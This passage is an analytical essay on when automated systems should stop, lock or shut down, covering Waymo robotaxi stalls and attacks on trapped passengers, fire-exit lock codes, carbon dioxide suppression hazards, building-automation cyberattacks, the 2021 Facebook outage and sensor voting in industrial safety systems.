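Dozens of Waymo's cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, in the traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. One resident sat in the jam for two hours. A minimal risk condition is supposed to be stable, but a car that waits long enough in a queue may run out of battery and lose its other options, including driving away when the road clears.

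Waymo's share of the blame for the jam is unclear, because the roads were congested anyway and Uber, one of the loudest accusers, is a commercial rival. But San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. According to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), Lurie wanted Waymo to prove that it could keep people moving before it deployed its cars in such conditions. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

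That same weekend, at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks in the road when they should have stopped, and one of the cars caught fire.

Blocked roads can also lead to deaths elsewhere. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) says the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. Some cars had blocked crews on their way to an emergency, and others had blocked a fire station's entrance. Fleets were much smaller then, and the figure may have been too low even at the time, because the companies did not disclose their own counts.

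Railways are the clearest exception to the default. In January 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. Its passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train, but nobody was hurt, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of such reports.

It happened again on Monday 16 November 2026, when a Waymo stopped on the tracks at a trolley station in San Diego's Little Italy and the crossing gates came down around it. SicurAUTO's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* reports that after a pause the car reversed, broke through the gate behind it and got clear, and that a train then passed in the background of the video. It says nobody was aboard. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local broadcaster CBS8, reports a station guard's account that two passengers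 had got out when they saw the gates falling, and that the empty car reversed straight afterwards.

Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* reported that many people who watched the video praised the car. They were probably right to approve, since getting off the rails was worth breaking a gate. But the car's software may not deserve the credit. Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the event, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), so it is unclear whether the software initiated the reverse or a remote worker suggested it. San Diego's transit agency is investigating why the car was on the tracks. Human drivers learn not to enter a crossing until there is room on the far side, and a car that followed this rule would rarely need to break a gate to avoid a train.

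Stopping is a good default only when nothing dangerous is coming towards the car and nobody urgently needs the space. Otherwise, the car should get clear of the hazard before stopping.

### The attacks on Waymo passengers

In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco with two other people when a man crossed in front of their Waymo, turned back and screamed at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. A taxi driver would have driven away, as Griffith reported in The New York Times, but the Waymo stayed where it was because Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by.

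The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. They could not drive away because the software does not let riders take over. Getting out seemed worse than staying because the man was pulling at the doors.

The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he wandered far enough away for the car to drive off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

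The attack on Sherman Watson was more violent. At about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May 2026, his Waymo was waiting at a red light in the city's Marina District when a man in a hooded top walked up and grabbed the front bumper. A second man joined him, and they took turns hitting the windscreen with stick-like objects, breaking the glass in front of Watson, who was in the front passenger seat.

A remote worker noticed that the car was not moving and called the police. Watson asked support to move the car, but the agent refused because someone was blocking it, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, a Chinese-language report based on the San Francisco Chronicle's. One of the men then struck the window beside Watson. "They're going to kill me," Watson told support as he dialled 911. Barmann writes that the incident lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn during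 it. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026).

In January, Waymo had told the regulator that riders could now honk the horn and use an on-screen prompt to signal that they urgently needed support. It is unclear why Watson could not reach the horn four months later.

Waymo's standard advice has long been to stay in the locked car when a pedestrian attacks it. ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* reported that in 2024 a man tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo with Robert Moreno and his partner inside. The man walked off after a few minutes, and Waymo later emailed the couple its advice to stay inside. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a video in which a man pulled a knife beside another stopped Waymo and then also walked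 off.

The advice to stay inside the car is reasonable when the attacker has only bare hands and will soon lose interest. It is poor advice against someone with a heavy tool, and much worse against fire. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, and the car burned. A rider who stayed inside would have been in grave danger.

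Some riders nonetheless prefer a car that does nothing. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on e-bikes surrounded it, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told Griffith he had felt safe, because a human driver might have panicked and escalated the situation, or made him hand over his wallet. He was also glad the car's cameras were recording the men.

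Amina Green said she had felt like a "sitting duck" when two men blocked her Waymo in 2024. She still thought Waymo was safer than ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable in other ways. Her comparison is fair, because a human driver can rescue a passenger but can also be the threat. Counting only the rescues when setting policy will make robotaxis look worse than they are.

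Waymo said of the Fulop case that its support team had stayed on the phone throughout and that such events are rare. After the attack on Green, it told KQED, a local public broadcaster, that such events were "exceedingly rare" among roughly 100,000 rides a week. That may well be true, but the fleet has grown. If one ride in a million ended in an attack like Watson's, such an attack would now happen about every two weeks. Waymo also reports that its cars have 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over the same distance. This is a strong argument for its caution in general, but crash figures don't count people trapped in an undamaged car.

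### How people exploit a car's caution

Stopping a robotaxi takes very little skill. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco did it by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. Other people have stood in front of a car, held its bumper or covered its sensors. Placing a cone on the bonnet or standing in the way works because the car is designed to stop in those situations.

Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin (2024), in *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour*, describe interaction attacks, in which an attacker who knows how a car reacts creates the situation that produces the reaction he wants. He doesn't need to break a password or tamper with a sensor. They compare this to an example from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, in which a mongoose makes false lunges at a snake until the snake strikes and leaves itself exposed. They are mainly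 concerned with one automated car manipulating another by the way it drives, but a person on foot can do much the same. Ordinary security testing may not catch this because there is no software flaw to find.

The researchers also cite work by Millard-Ball, who analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken. A pedestrian gains a little time by stepping out, but risks that the driver is drunk, distracted or unwilling to give way. Let b be the benefit of crossing at once, h the harm of a collision and q the chance that the car fails to yield. Stepping out pays when:

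b > q × h

If a collision would be 10,000 times as bad for the pedestrian as waiting, he should step out only if q, the chance that the car fails to yield, is below 1 in 10,000. He therefore waits if human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 times, but steps out in front of a robotaxi if it fails once in 100,000 times, as does everyone else who has noticed the difference. The same calculation applies to a man who wants to hold a car in place while he hits it. Much of what deters him from doing this to a human driver is the fear that the driver will accelerate.

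A designer could restore people's fear of being hit only if the car sometimes did hit someone, and that person might be a child who had misjudged the gap. Varying the response at random, as REACT does to confuse hackers, doesn't help, because the car would still have to hit someone some of the time.

It is better to deter attackers in other ways, most obviously by identifying them afterwards. Prosecutors charged one San Francisco man with felony vandalism after four documented incidents involving Waymos. But Barmann reported that Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack on him, and that the police, who recorded it only as "malicious mischief", could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. The cameras that reassured Sorman-Nilsson protect passengers much less if the company withholds the footage.

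False sensor readings are a more technical version of the same problem. A phantom object, like the one in RAIL's lidar test, exploits the car's caution by making it brake for nothing. An attacker can also hide a real object so that the car carries on when it should brake. Requiring more evidence before the software registers an obstacle makes the first attack harder but the second easier. Cross-checking several kinds of sensor helps with both, if their errors are independent.

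### Should the car ever push past a person?

If a self-driving car never moves when someone is close to it, anyone can trap its passengers for as long as they like, but if it pushes through, it may injure a bystander or mistake a harmless person for an attacker. After the Fulop attack, the local news site SFist asked whether the car should have tried to get away, even if it might have struck the attacker or a pedestrian.

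Waymo already lets its software break some road rules when there is a good reason. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo representative Ludwick explained that these rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line. In the terms used earlier, Waymo treats the double line as a soft constraint and the person beside the car as something close to a hard one.

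A self-driving car can endanger people if it weighs hazards badly. In May 2026 seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed motorway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo said in its recall filing that the cars might do this by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or because they failed to recognise the roadworks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The software may therefore have driven cars at speed towards road workers while trying to avoid another danger. Waymo updated the software and returned to motorways in July, but the incursions continued.

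The people blocking a car may have every right to do so, and a program that has trouble with a police roadblock should not decide which people it may drive at. In November 2026 a driverless Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, citing this incident and repeated entries into construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo also paused motorway service in its other cities. SicurAUTO reports that Waymo recalled its cars the same month over their response to emergency workers directing traffic, after a collision in which the officer giving directions had been temporarily out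 of view.

The rarity of attacks makes this worse, because most people who set off a threat detector would be jaywalking, hailing the wrong car or picking up a dropped phone.

In the two San Francisco attacks, though, nobody doubted the threat. Fulop's group was on the phone to support throughout, and in Watson's case a remote worker had called the police before he asked for help. Neither car had a way out without hitting someone, so a better threat detector would not have freed them. Driving off would have required either accepting injury to the attacker, which raises the ethics of defensive force, or searching harder for a clear path.

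Without adopting a more aggressive policy, Waymo could improve most in that search. Watson remembered the road around him as empty, and the first man was holding the front of the car. If nobody stood behind it, the car could have reversed, as the one in San Diego did. A trained agent who could see all around the car could approve such a move. This would provide the human confirmation that Koopman wanted before the Cruise car moved again. Robotaxis could also leave more space ahead at red lights to give themselves room to pull out.

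This would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, because five men surrounded his car. Even creeping forward can injure someone. The Cruise car never went faster than 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. When attackers completely surround a car, the remaining defences are the horn, the cameras, strong glass and a quick call to the police. These may not be enough, and a company that asks riders to rely on them should say so before the ride.

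Letting riders take the wheel would give them one more option in an attack. A person can drive a Waymo manually. The San Francisco Standard's *A stalled Waymo brought Kamala Harris’ motorcade to a halt in SF* (2024) reported that a police officer climbed into a Waymo that had stalled in front of the vice president's motorcade and drove it out of the way. But many riders take a robotaxi because they are drunk, cannot drive or have no licence, and a frightened rider could easily run over the attacker or a bystander.

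Most of Waymo's changes in 2026 have concerned communication. Besides the horn and the urgent-support prompt, its January filing describes a tool that lets agents arrange a replacement ride after an interrupted trip, and a team that prepares for emergencies. In November, a San Francisco rider found a loaded gun on his seat. CBS News' *San Francisco Waymo passenger finds loaded gun in robotaxi* reports that, according to Waymo, a specialist spoke to him before calling 911, and the company was reviewing its customer service in the case. None of these measures lets the car leave while a hostile person stands beside it. Fulop had said he would avoid Waymo at night until the company changed its policy of not intervening.

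## When should a building lock doors or release gas on its own?

People have less choice about a building's locks and alarms than about robotaxis, which they can avoid by taking the bus. A landlord or employer picked the building's systems, often years before they arrived, and many people don't know an automatic one is there until a door won't open.

In a large office block, a building automation system runs the heating, ventilation, lighting and window shutters. It often exchanges signals with the door locks, lifts and fire alarm. Small controllers read sensors and switch equipment on and off, and a central computer coordinates them, sometimes over the internet from another town.

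When a smoke detector goes off, the central system may send the lifts to the ground floor, stop fans that would spread the smoke and unlock the exits. If a motion sensor detects an intruder at night, the system may lock doors and alert a guard. During a cyberattack, it may cut its outside connection or restart its controllers. These responses can undermine each other. Unlocking the exits during a fire can also let thieves in, and locking the doors when an intruder is already inside traps everyone else with him.

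### Why escape comes before security

The simplest fail-safe lock is an electromagnet that grips a steel plate on the door only while current flows. A fail-secure lock holds the door with a bolt or latch that needs electricity to release.

For an ordinary exit, a designer can avoid most of the conflict by locking the door only from the outside. In a power cut, a fail-secure lock can keep the outside handle disabled while the inside handle still retracts the latch.

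Stairwell doors are harder, because people may need to go through them in either direction. Someone who flees into a stairwell and meets smoke has to get back onto another floor through a door that tenants normally keep locked. Earlier editions of the International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt and amend, relied on a switch to release these doors. The lock maker SDC (2022) asked what would happen if the fire brigade had not yet arrived to operate the switch, or if the power failed. Under the 2024 edition, the locks must also release on a power failure or on a fire alarm in the area that the stairwell serves. The doors must stay latched when the locks release, so that they keep out smoke until someone turns the handle.

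Fire codes generally put escape first because people may die within minutes if a door stays locked in a fire. Unlocking it needlessly may allow a theft, but a guard can lock it again. If staying locked in a fire is 1,000 times as bad as unlocking needlessly, then by the threshold rule the door should unlock whenever the chance of a fire is above about 0.1%.

Shops dislike unlocked fire exits because thieves run out through them, and care homes worry that confused residents will wander into traffic. A delayed-egress door is a compromise. When someone pushes the bar, an alarm sounds, and the door unlocks after 15 seconds, or after 30 if the local authority approves, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Understanding Delayed Egress*. Under the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)*, no one can cancel the unlocking once someone has tried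 to leave, not even a guard who thinks that person is a thief.

The delay must not apply in an emergency. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) compares the conditions in the two main American families of model codes, the I-Codes and those of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). The table combines both sets of conditions.

| What happens | When the door unlocks |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes the bar | After 15 seconds, or 30 where the authority approves |
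| The sprinklers start | At once |
| One heat detector, or at most two smoke detectors, go off | At once |
| Power to the lock fails | At once |
| Someone releases it from the fire command centre | At once |
| Someone pushes the bar to get away from an attacker | After the full delay |

The rule lets an installer wait for a second smoke detector but not for a second heat detector, presumably because dust or burnt toast can set off a smoke detector. As with the reactor's intrusion detectors, a threat is much more likely to be real if a second, independent detector also raises an alarm.

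The last row follows from the others. The door's sensors detect fire but not an attacker, so someone fleeing a man with a knife could be held at the locked door for fifteen seconds. The codes limit this danger but don't remove it. For instance, *D.C. Mun. Regs. tit. 12, r. 12-H1010* allows only one delayed door on an escape route, so the delays can't add up.

If a fail-safe lock has its own backup battery and the mains fail during a fire, the door stays locked when it should open. iDigHardware notes that the codes do not directly address whether such a battery is acceptable. Ideally, the lock and the fire alarm share one standby supply, so that the alarm can still release the door.

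The software that controls the lock can also crash, or an attacker can take it over. For some electrically locked exits, New York City's code, as published by American Legal Publishing, requires the release to cut power to the lock directly, "independent of other electronics", so the door opens whatever state the computer is in.

The codes require less automation where people can release the lock themselves. Some magnetic locks have a switch in the door lever that releases the lock when someone turns it. For these locks, according to iDigHardware, the 2024 I-Codes do not require the building to have a fire protection system or the lock to release when a fire alarm sounds. The lock must still release when the power fails.

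Thieves can exploit a door that unlocks for a fire alarm, much as pedestrians exploit a robotaxi's caution, and one NFPA rule seems to account for this. It covers lift lobbies with locked doors and no direct way to the stairs. According to iDigHardware, the lock must release on a signal from the sprinklers or the fire alarm, unless the alarm came from a manual call box. Otherwise anyone could pull the box and walk through. But this means a person who notices a fire before the detectors do can't open the door by pulling the box. The rule also requires a two-way communication system, so that person can at least ask someone else to open it.

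### How carbon dioxide protects equipment and kills people

Carbon dioxide released unnecessarily can kill everyone in the room, while a door unlocked unnecessarily seldom hurts anyone. The gas is nonetheless very effective against fires. It doesn't conduct electricity and leaves no residue, so it can put out a fire in live switchgear or under a computer-room floor without ruining the equipment that survived. It works mainly by absorbing heat until the flame is too cool to sustain itself, according to *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a US Environmental Protection Agency review from around 2000.

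A system that floods a whole room must bring the gas concentration to at least 34%. Above 17%, people lose control of their movements, pass out and die within a minute of first breathing the gas. The concentration needed to protect the machines is therefore at least twice the lethal level, so several stages have to keep people and gas apart.

When sensors detect heat or smoke, a system on land may release the gas automatically. At sea, the international rules that EPA reviewed forbade automatic release, except from systems aimed directly at one piece of equipment. For most larger systems, the US Coast Guard required someone to operate two separate controls, so that a single mistake could not release the gas.

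An alarm warns people to leave. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires one if the design concentration is above 4%, as it is in practically every carbon dioxide system.

A timer should delay the gas while people get out. Coast Guard rules require a delay of at least 20 seconds on larger ship systems. The timer should also delay the automatic door closers, because they seal the room. Twenty seconds may be enough in a small switch room, but EPA notes that evacuating very large or cluttered spaces has proved difficult. Once the discharge begins, people also have to cope with noise, poor visibility and the effect of the gas on their brains.

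**Abort switch.** On many gas systems, someone who can see that there is no fire can pause the countdown by holding down a switch, typically near the exit. This is dangerous with a lethal gas, because the person holding the switch may have to stay in the room that the gas is about to fill. A human decision doesn't guarantee safety either. EPA describes automatic systems in Japanese car parks that have a manual override, and it attributes an accident in one Japanese car park to operator error.

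A **lock-out valve** can block the pipe between the gas cylinders and the room. If someone closes the valve before a crew starts work, no detector, timer or computer can release gas through that pipe. NFPA 12, the American standard for these systems, requires a lock-out when people who don't know the system are in the space. The room then has no gas protection until someone reopens the valve.

EPA found 51 incidents involving extinguishing gas from 1975 to the late 1990s, in which 72 people died and 145 were injured. Older records bring the totals to 119 deaths and 152 injuries. The true figures are probably higher, because agencies had no duty to report incidents and records of fire deaths seldom include which extinguishing gas was present. The count can't be used to calculate an accident rate because it leaves out every discharge that hurt nobody, and one aluminium company alone averaged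 about 600 discharges a year.

Most of the accidents that EPA found happened during maintenance or testing, although deaths in real fires were harder to trace. On a navy supply ship, a man working on an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve. At the Murray Ohio Manufacturing Company, workers set off a detector while installing something near it. Two people died aboard the cargo ship *Cape Diamond* during a test that should have released only a puff of gas. Nobody had cleared the engine room, and the main valve had not closed completely. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues safety alert engine room C02 systems* describes two accidental releases that endangered Coast Guard marine inspectors as well as the crew.

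Alarms and delays may do little to protect someone who accidentally steps on a valve. EPA suspected that the regulations protected people adequately only when a discharge was planned, but it called this speculative and noted accidents in which following the rules had protected people. It had stronger evidence that crews skip steps. For example, sailors on USS *Sumter* had left out three of the four preliminary steps on their instruction card.

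Automatic gas release is easiest to defend in a room that people rarely enter, such as an unstaffed switchgear building, where a needless discharge may cost little more than the replacement gas. If someone may be inside, a false alarm could kill them, and better fire detection won't help unless the system can also detect whether the room is empty. American rules nevertheless allowed carbon dioxide in occupied areas. One insurer suggested a longer delay only when someone is in the room, which would give people more time to leave but depends on detecting them reliably. Closing the gas valve protects a maintenance crew more reliably than such a delay.

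Releasing carbon dioxide into an empty room can still endanger people nearby, who may need a warning. The gas is heavier than air and can flow unseen into pits, tunnels and passageways. In deliberate tests at a University of Iowa waste store and an A.O. Smith car-parts factory, it escaped into adjacent areas.

### When attackers reach the controllers

Around the start of November 2016, two blocks of flats in Lappeenranta, Finland, lost their heating and hot water in freezing weather. OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) cites a statement from Valtia, which managed the buildings. The automation system had issued strange alarms and was restarting every few minutes under a flood of bogus internet traffic. Valtia's staff could not reach it remotely.

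*Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual review of the Finnish communications regulator Viestintävirasto, reports that the attackers used the controllers only as easy tools for attacking a target outside Finland, and that the controllers could not cope with the extra traffic. By this account, neither the heating nor the tenants were the target, though many retellings describe the incident as an attack on the heating.

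Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reports that the controllers responded to the attack by rebooting repeatedly, so the heating never worked. It is unclear whether the restarts were a deliberate safeguard or crashes, and the regulator's account fits either. Restarting works well for software that has frozen once, but it is useless against continuous attack traffic because the controller faces the same traffic when it comes back up.

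A better design would count the restarts and, after the third, disconnect from the network and keep heating the building from a local thermostat. Valtia eventually did something similar by hand when it switched the systems to manual and moved them behind firewalls, according to Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016). ITPro's *DDoS attacks leave Finland housing without heating* reports that many Finns asked why the heating had needed an internet connection at all. A boiler can run without one, though a connection saves a caretaker some trips.

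Attackers can use a protective feature against a building's owners. In 2021 a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers in an office building. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that attackers had come in through an unsecured internet connection, wiped three-quarters of the devices and locked them with their own password. The devices used KNX, a building-control standard common in Europe, which includes the password feature to prevent strangers from reprogramming a device. For several weeks, staff had to work the lights from the circuit breakers.

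In *House of Br1cks*, Eberstaller reports that the manufacturers could not unlock the devices and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000. He and his colleagues at the security firm Limes Security found the password in the memory of a device that lacked the usual protection. The attackers had used the same password on every device, so the firm had the building working again within half an hour.

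KNX's support page had warned that nobody could reset a forgotten password from outside, because a reset would make the protection meaningless. But a lock that its owner can never reopen protects the device's settings in a way that harms the building. An attacker can try any reset that an owner can use, but an attacker on the internet can't press a button inside a locked electrical cabinet. Eberstaller found that most similar devices have some kind of factory reset.

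The attacks have continued. On 15 July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), added the KNX weakness to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, under the label "Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism". Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reports that no software patch exists, because the weakness is in the standard, and that scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet. The number of systems that attackers have locked is unknown.

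CISA's *ICS Advisory* recommends that installers set the password first and give it to the building's owner. This should stop the attack, but an owner who loses the password ends up in much the same position as a victim. Other building standards have problems too. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, by Marek, Oberli and colleagues, describes a Swiss test installation that runs several of them. A hackathon there found critical flaws, including one type that lets an attacker run commands on the equipment.

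### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's name servers cut themselves off from the internet, though no one had attacked them. Name servers translate an address such as facebook.com into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Facebook's name servers announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them, and they withdraw the announcement if they lose contact with the company's data centres, since this usually means that their own connection is faulty. That day Facebook's whole internal network went down, so the name servers at every site withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, although they still worked (Facebook, 2021).

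ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* points out that the rule is sensible when a few sites have trouble, because users go to the next nearest one. It is disastrous when all the sites fail together, because the servers all follow it at the same moment, much as the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco's power cut all followed theirs. The rule could have had an exception for that case. Keeping the name servers online would not have restored Facebook, because the data centres were still cut off, but losing the name servers also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair.

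Engineers therefore had to go to the data centres in person, where physical security slowed them down. Facebook confirmed the delay, and Engadget quotes its explanation that the buildings are "hard to get into" and the equipment inside is hard to modify. Employees told The New York Times that their digital badges had stopped working. According to Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, which relays that report, even security engineers who had come to assess the outage could not get into the server areas.

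A badge reader that keeps its own recent copy of the staff list can open a door when the network is down, but a dismissed employee's badge might work for a few hours longer. That seems a small risk to accept for a room that engineers must enter to repair the network.

### What the occupants can reach

Unlike Facebook's engineers, most people in a building don't know what has locked them out or whom to call. Eberstaller reports that a dentist's equipment in the German office block stopped because the automation system no longer supplied compressed air. The dentist had probably never heard of KNX. Official advice is that the building's owner should hold the password, and a tenant who had it would still need an engineer to use it.

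Even simple controls are often out of reach of the people who need them. The fire command centre can release a delayed door, but the person pushing on it is somewhere else, so the codes rely on a sign. Washington's sign reads "PUSH UNTIL ALARM SOUNDS. DOOR CAN BE OPENED IN 15 [30] SECONDS." Without it, someone might push once, conclude that the exit is locked and turn back towards the fire.

EPA found that American authorities did not require carbon dioxide warning signs in any language but English, and it recommended adding the main language of workers who don't read English. Maintenance and cleaning crews need the warning more than regular staff do, because they may be in the room for the first time and are often the people who set off the gas.

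## When should an industrial plant shut itself down?

A refinery or chemical works usually has two automatic systems. The control system runs the process by continuously adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. The safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement passes a set limit, which may not happen for years. It then brings the process to a safe state, usually by stopping it. It responds the same way whether an attacker, a broken part or a tired operator is responsible, since high pressure can burst a pipe in each case. Because it doesn't have to identify the cause, it avoids most of the guesswork that makes intrusion detectors unreliable.

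### From the sensor to the valve

A safety instrumented system combines sensors, logic solvers and final elements, according to the industry definition in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. The logic solver is a computer that compares the sensors' readings with the limit. The final element, most often a valve, physically stops the process.

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline in which a section that can withstand 139 bar, or about 139 times atmospheric pressure, feeds one that can withstand only 48 bar. If at least two of three pressure transmitters measure 48 bar or more, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves. The valves are placed one after the other, so either can stop the flow alone.

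Engineers build most of these systems so that a power cut or a failed part also triggers the shutdown. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that the protective equipment can then interrupt a process even when it is running normally.

The safety system has its own sensors and computer because a failure of the control system often creates the danger. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses a storage tank as an example. If the control valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow. A safety system that relied on the same level sensor and computer could miss the overflow for the same reason the control system did, so the tank gets a second sensor, a second computer and a separate shutdown valve. The separation also means that an attacker who has taken over the control system would still have to break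 into the safety system.

In practice, the two systems often share equipment or data. *Safety instrumented functions and systems* describes designs in which the safety system shuts the ordinary control valve instead of having its own. This saves a valve, but if the shared valve sticks open, neither system can close it. Control-room staff also want to see the safety system's readings on their screens, which requires some kind of connection.

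### Why a shutdown can be dangerous

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, classes a spurious trip as a safe failure because the process ends up in its safe state. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, contrasts this with OREDA, an oil industry reliability database, which classes it as a critical failure because production stops. The word "safe" is also misleading because people can get hurt while the plant is shutting down or restarting.

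A plant that shuts itself down has to be restarted, which can be dangerous. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists hazards during restoration alongside lost production and stress on equipment. Operators have to refill vessels, relight burners and take the process through temperatures and pressures at which it seldom runs. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people according to E&E News, happened while workers were starting up a unit after maintenance.

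Shutting down a plant can itself damage a pipe. When a valve suddenly stops a moving liquid, the liquid's momentum produces a pressure wave called water hammer. The rise in pressure is roughly the liquid's density times the speed of the wave times the change in the liquid's speed. For water flowing at 2 metres per second, with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, this is 1,000 × 1,200 × 2, or 2.4 million pascals (24 bar). The pressure rises by the full amount if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes ten seconds in a pipe 6 kilometres long. An emergency valve therefore has to close slowly enough to avoid a damaging surge, but still in time to prevent the accident.

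A refinery that has shut down still contains unprocessed gas. Operators usually send it to a flare, a tall stack with a flame at the top. Burning the gas is much safer than releasing it, but it makes noise and often smoke, and turns any sulphur into sulphur dioxide, which people nearby may breathe.

A shutdown can also harm customers. In May 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The attackers are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and filling stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. People made that decision, but an automatic rule to stop at any sign of intrusion would also have shut the pipeline down.

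Frequent trips also make the plant less safe in the long run. Ye warns that operators stop trusting a safety system that keeps tripping for no reason, and may bypass it, sometimes permanently. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, requires designers to set a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often neglect this, partly because the standards provide no formula for it.

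Designers can limit some of these costs by having the system shut down only part of the plant. It might cut off the fuel or feed but keep the cooling pumps running, so that the plant can restart much sooner. This works only if the plant can safely stay in that state until the repair is finished.

### How many sensors should have to agree?

A pressure sensor can fail by missing dangerous pressure or by reporting dangerous pressure that isn't there. Adding sensors makes one of these failures less likely and can make the other more likely, depending on how many sensors must agree before the plant stops.

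Let λ be the rate at which a sensor fails unnoticed, so that it would miss a real danger, and let T be the time between the tests that reveal such failures. If λ is one failure per million hours and T is a year (8,760 hours), then λT is 0.00876, or a chance of just under 1% that the sensor fails between tests. On average it fails halfway through the year and stays useless until the next test. The average chance that a single sensor is dead when the plant needs it is therefore:

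λT / 2 = 0.00438, or about 1 in 230

With two sensors, either of which can stop the plant ("one out of two"), the protection fails only if both are dead. The chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². Averaged over the period between tests, this becomes:

(λT)² / 3 = 0.0000256, or about 1 in 39,000

With three sensors, two of which must agree ("two out of three"), the protection fails if any two are dead. There are three possible pairs, and each contributes (λT)² / 3, so the total is:

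(λT)² = 0.0000767, or about 1 in 13,000

Each sensor falsely reports danger at a rate s, here five times per million hours, and takes a time R to repair, here 24 hours. A plant with a single sensor therefore trips spuriously at rate s, or about once every 23 years. With one out of two, either sensor can trip the plant, so the rate doubles to 2s, or once every 11 years. With two out of three, one sensor must falsely report danger (at a rate of 3s), and one of the other two must do the same before the first is repaired (with a chance of 2sR). The rate is therefore 6s²R, or 3.6 spurious trips per billion hours, about one every 32,000 years.

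No real plant achieves that last figure. The formulas hold only if sensors fail independently, but three sensors of the same make can freeze on the same night, and one technician can miscalibrate all of them. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and usually assume that a fixed fraction of all failures, β, affects every sensor at once. This adds βλT / 2 to the chance of failing on demand, and βs to the spurious-trip rate for two out of three. The table shows the results for β = 10%.

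| Sensors that must agree | Chance of missing a danger, if failures are independent | The same, if 10% are shared | Time between spurious trips, if failures are independent | The same, if 10% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 | 23 years | 23 years |
| One of two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 11 years | 11 years |
| Two of three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 32,000 years | 230 years |

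Shared causes of failure make two-out-of-three voting about 140 times as likely to trip the plant needlessly and more than six times as likely to miss a danger. They account for about seven-eighths of the chance that voting still misses a danger. A fourth sensor of the same kind would therefore barely help, but a sensor that works on a different principle, or that a different technician calibrates, might help a great deal.

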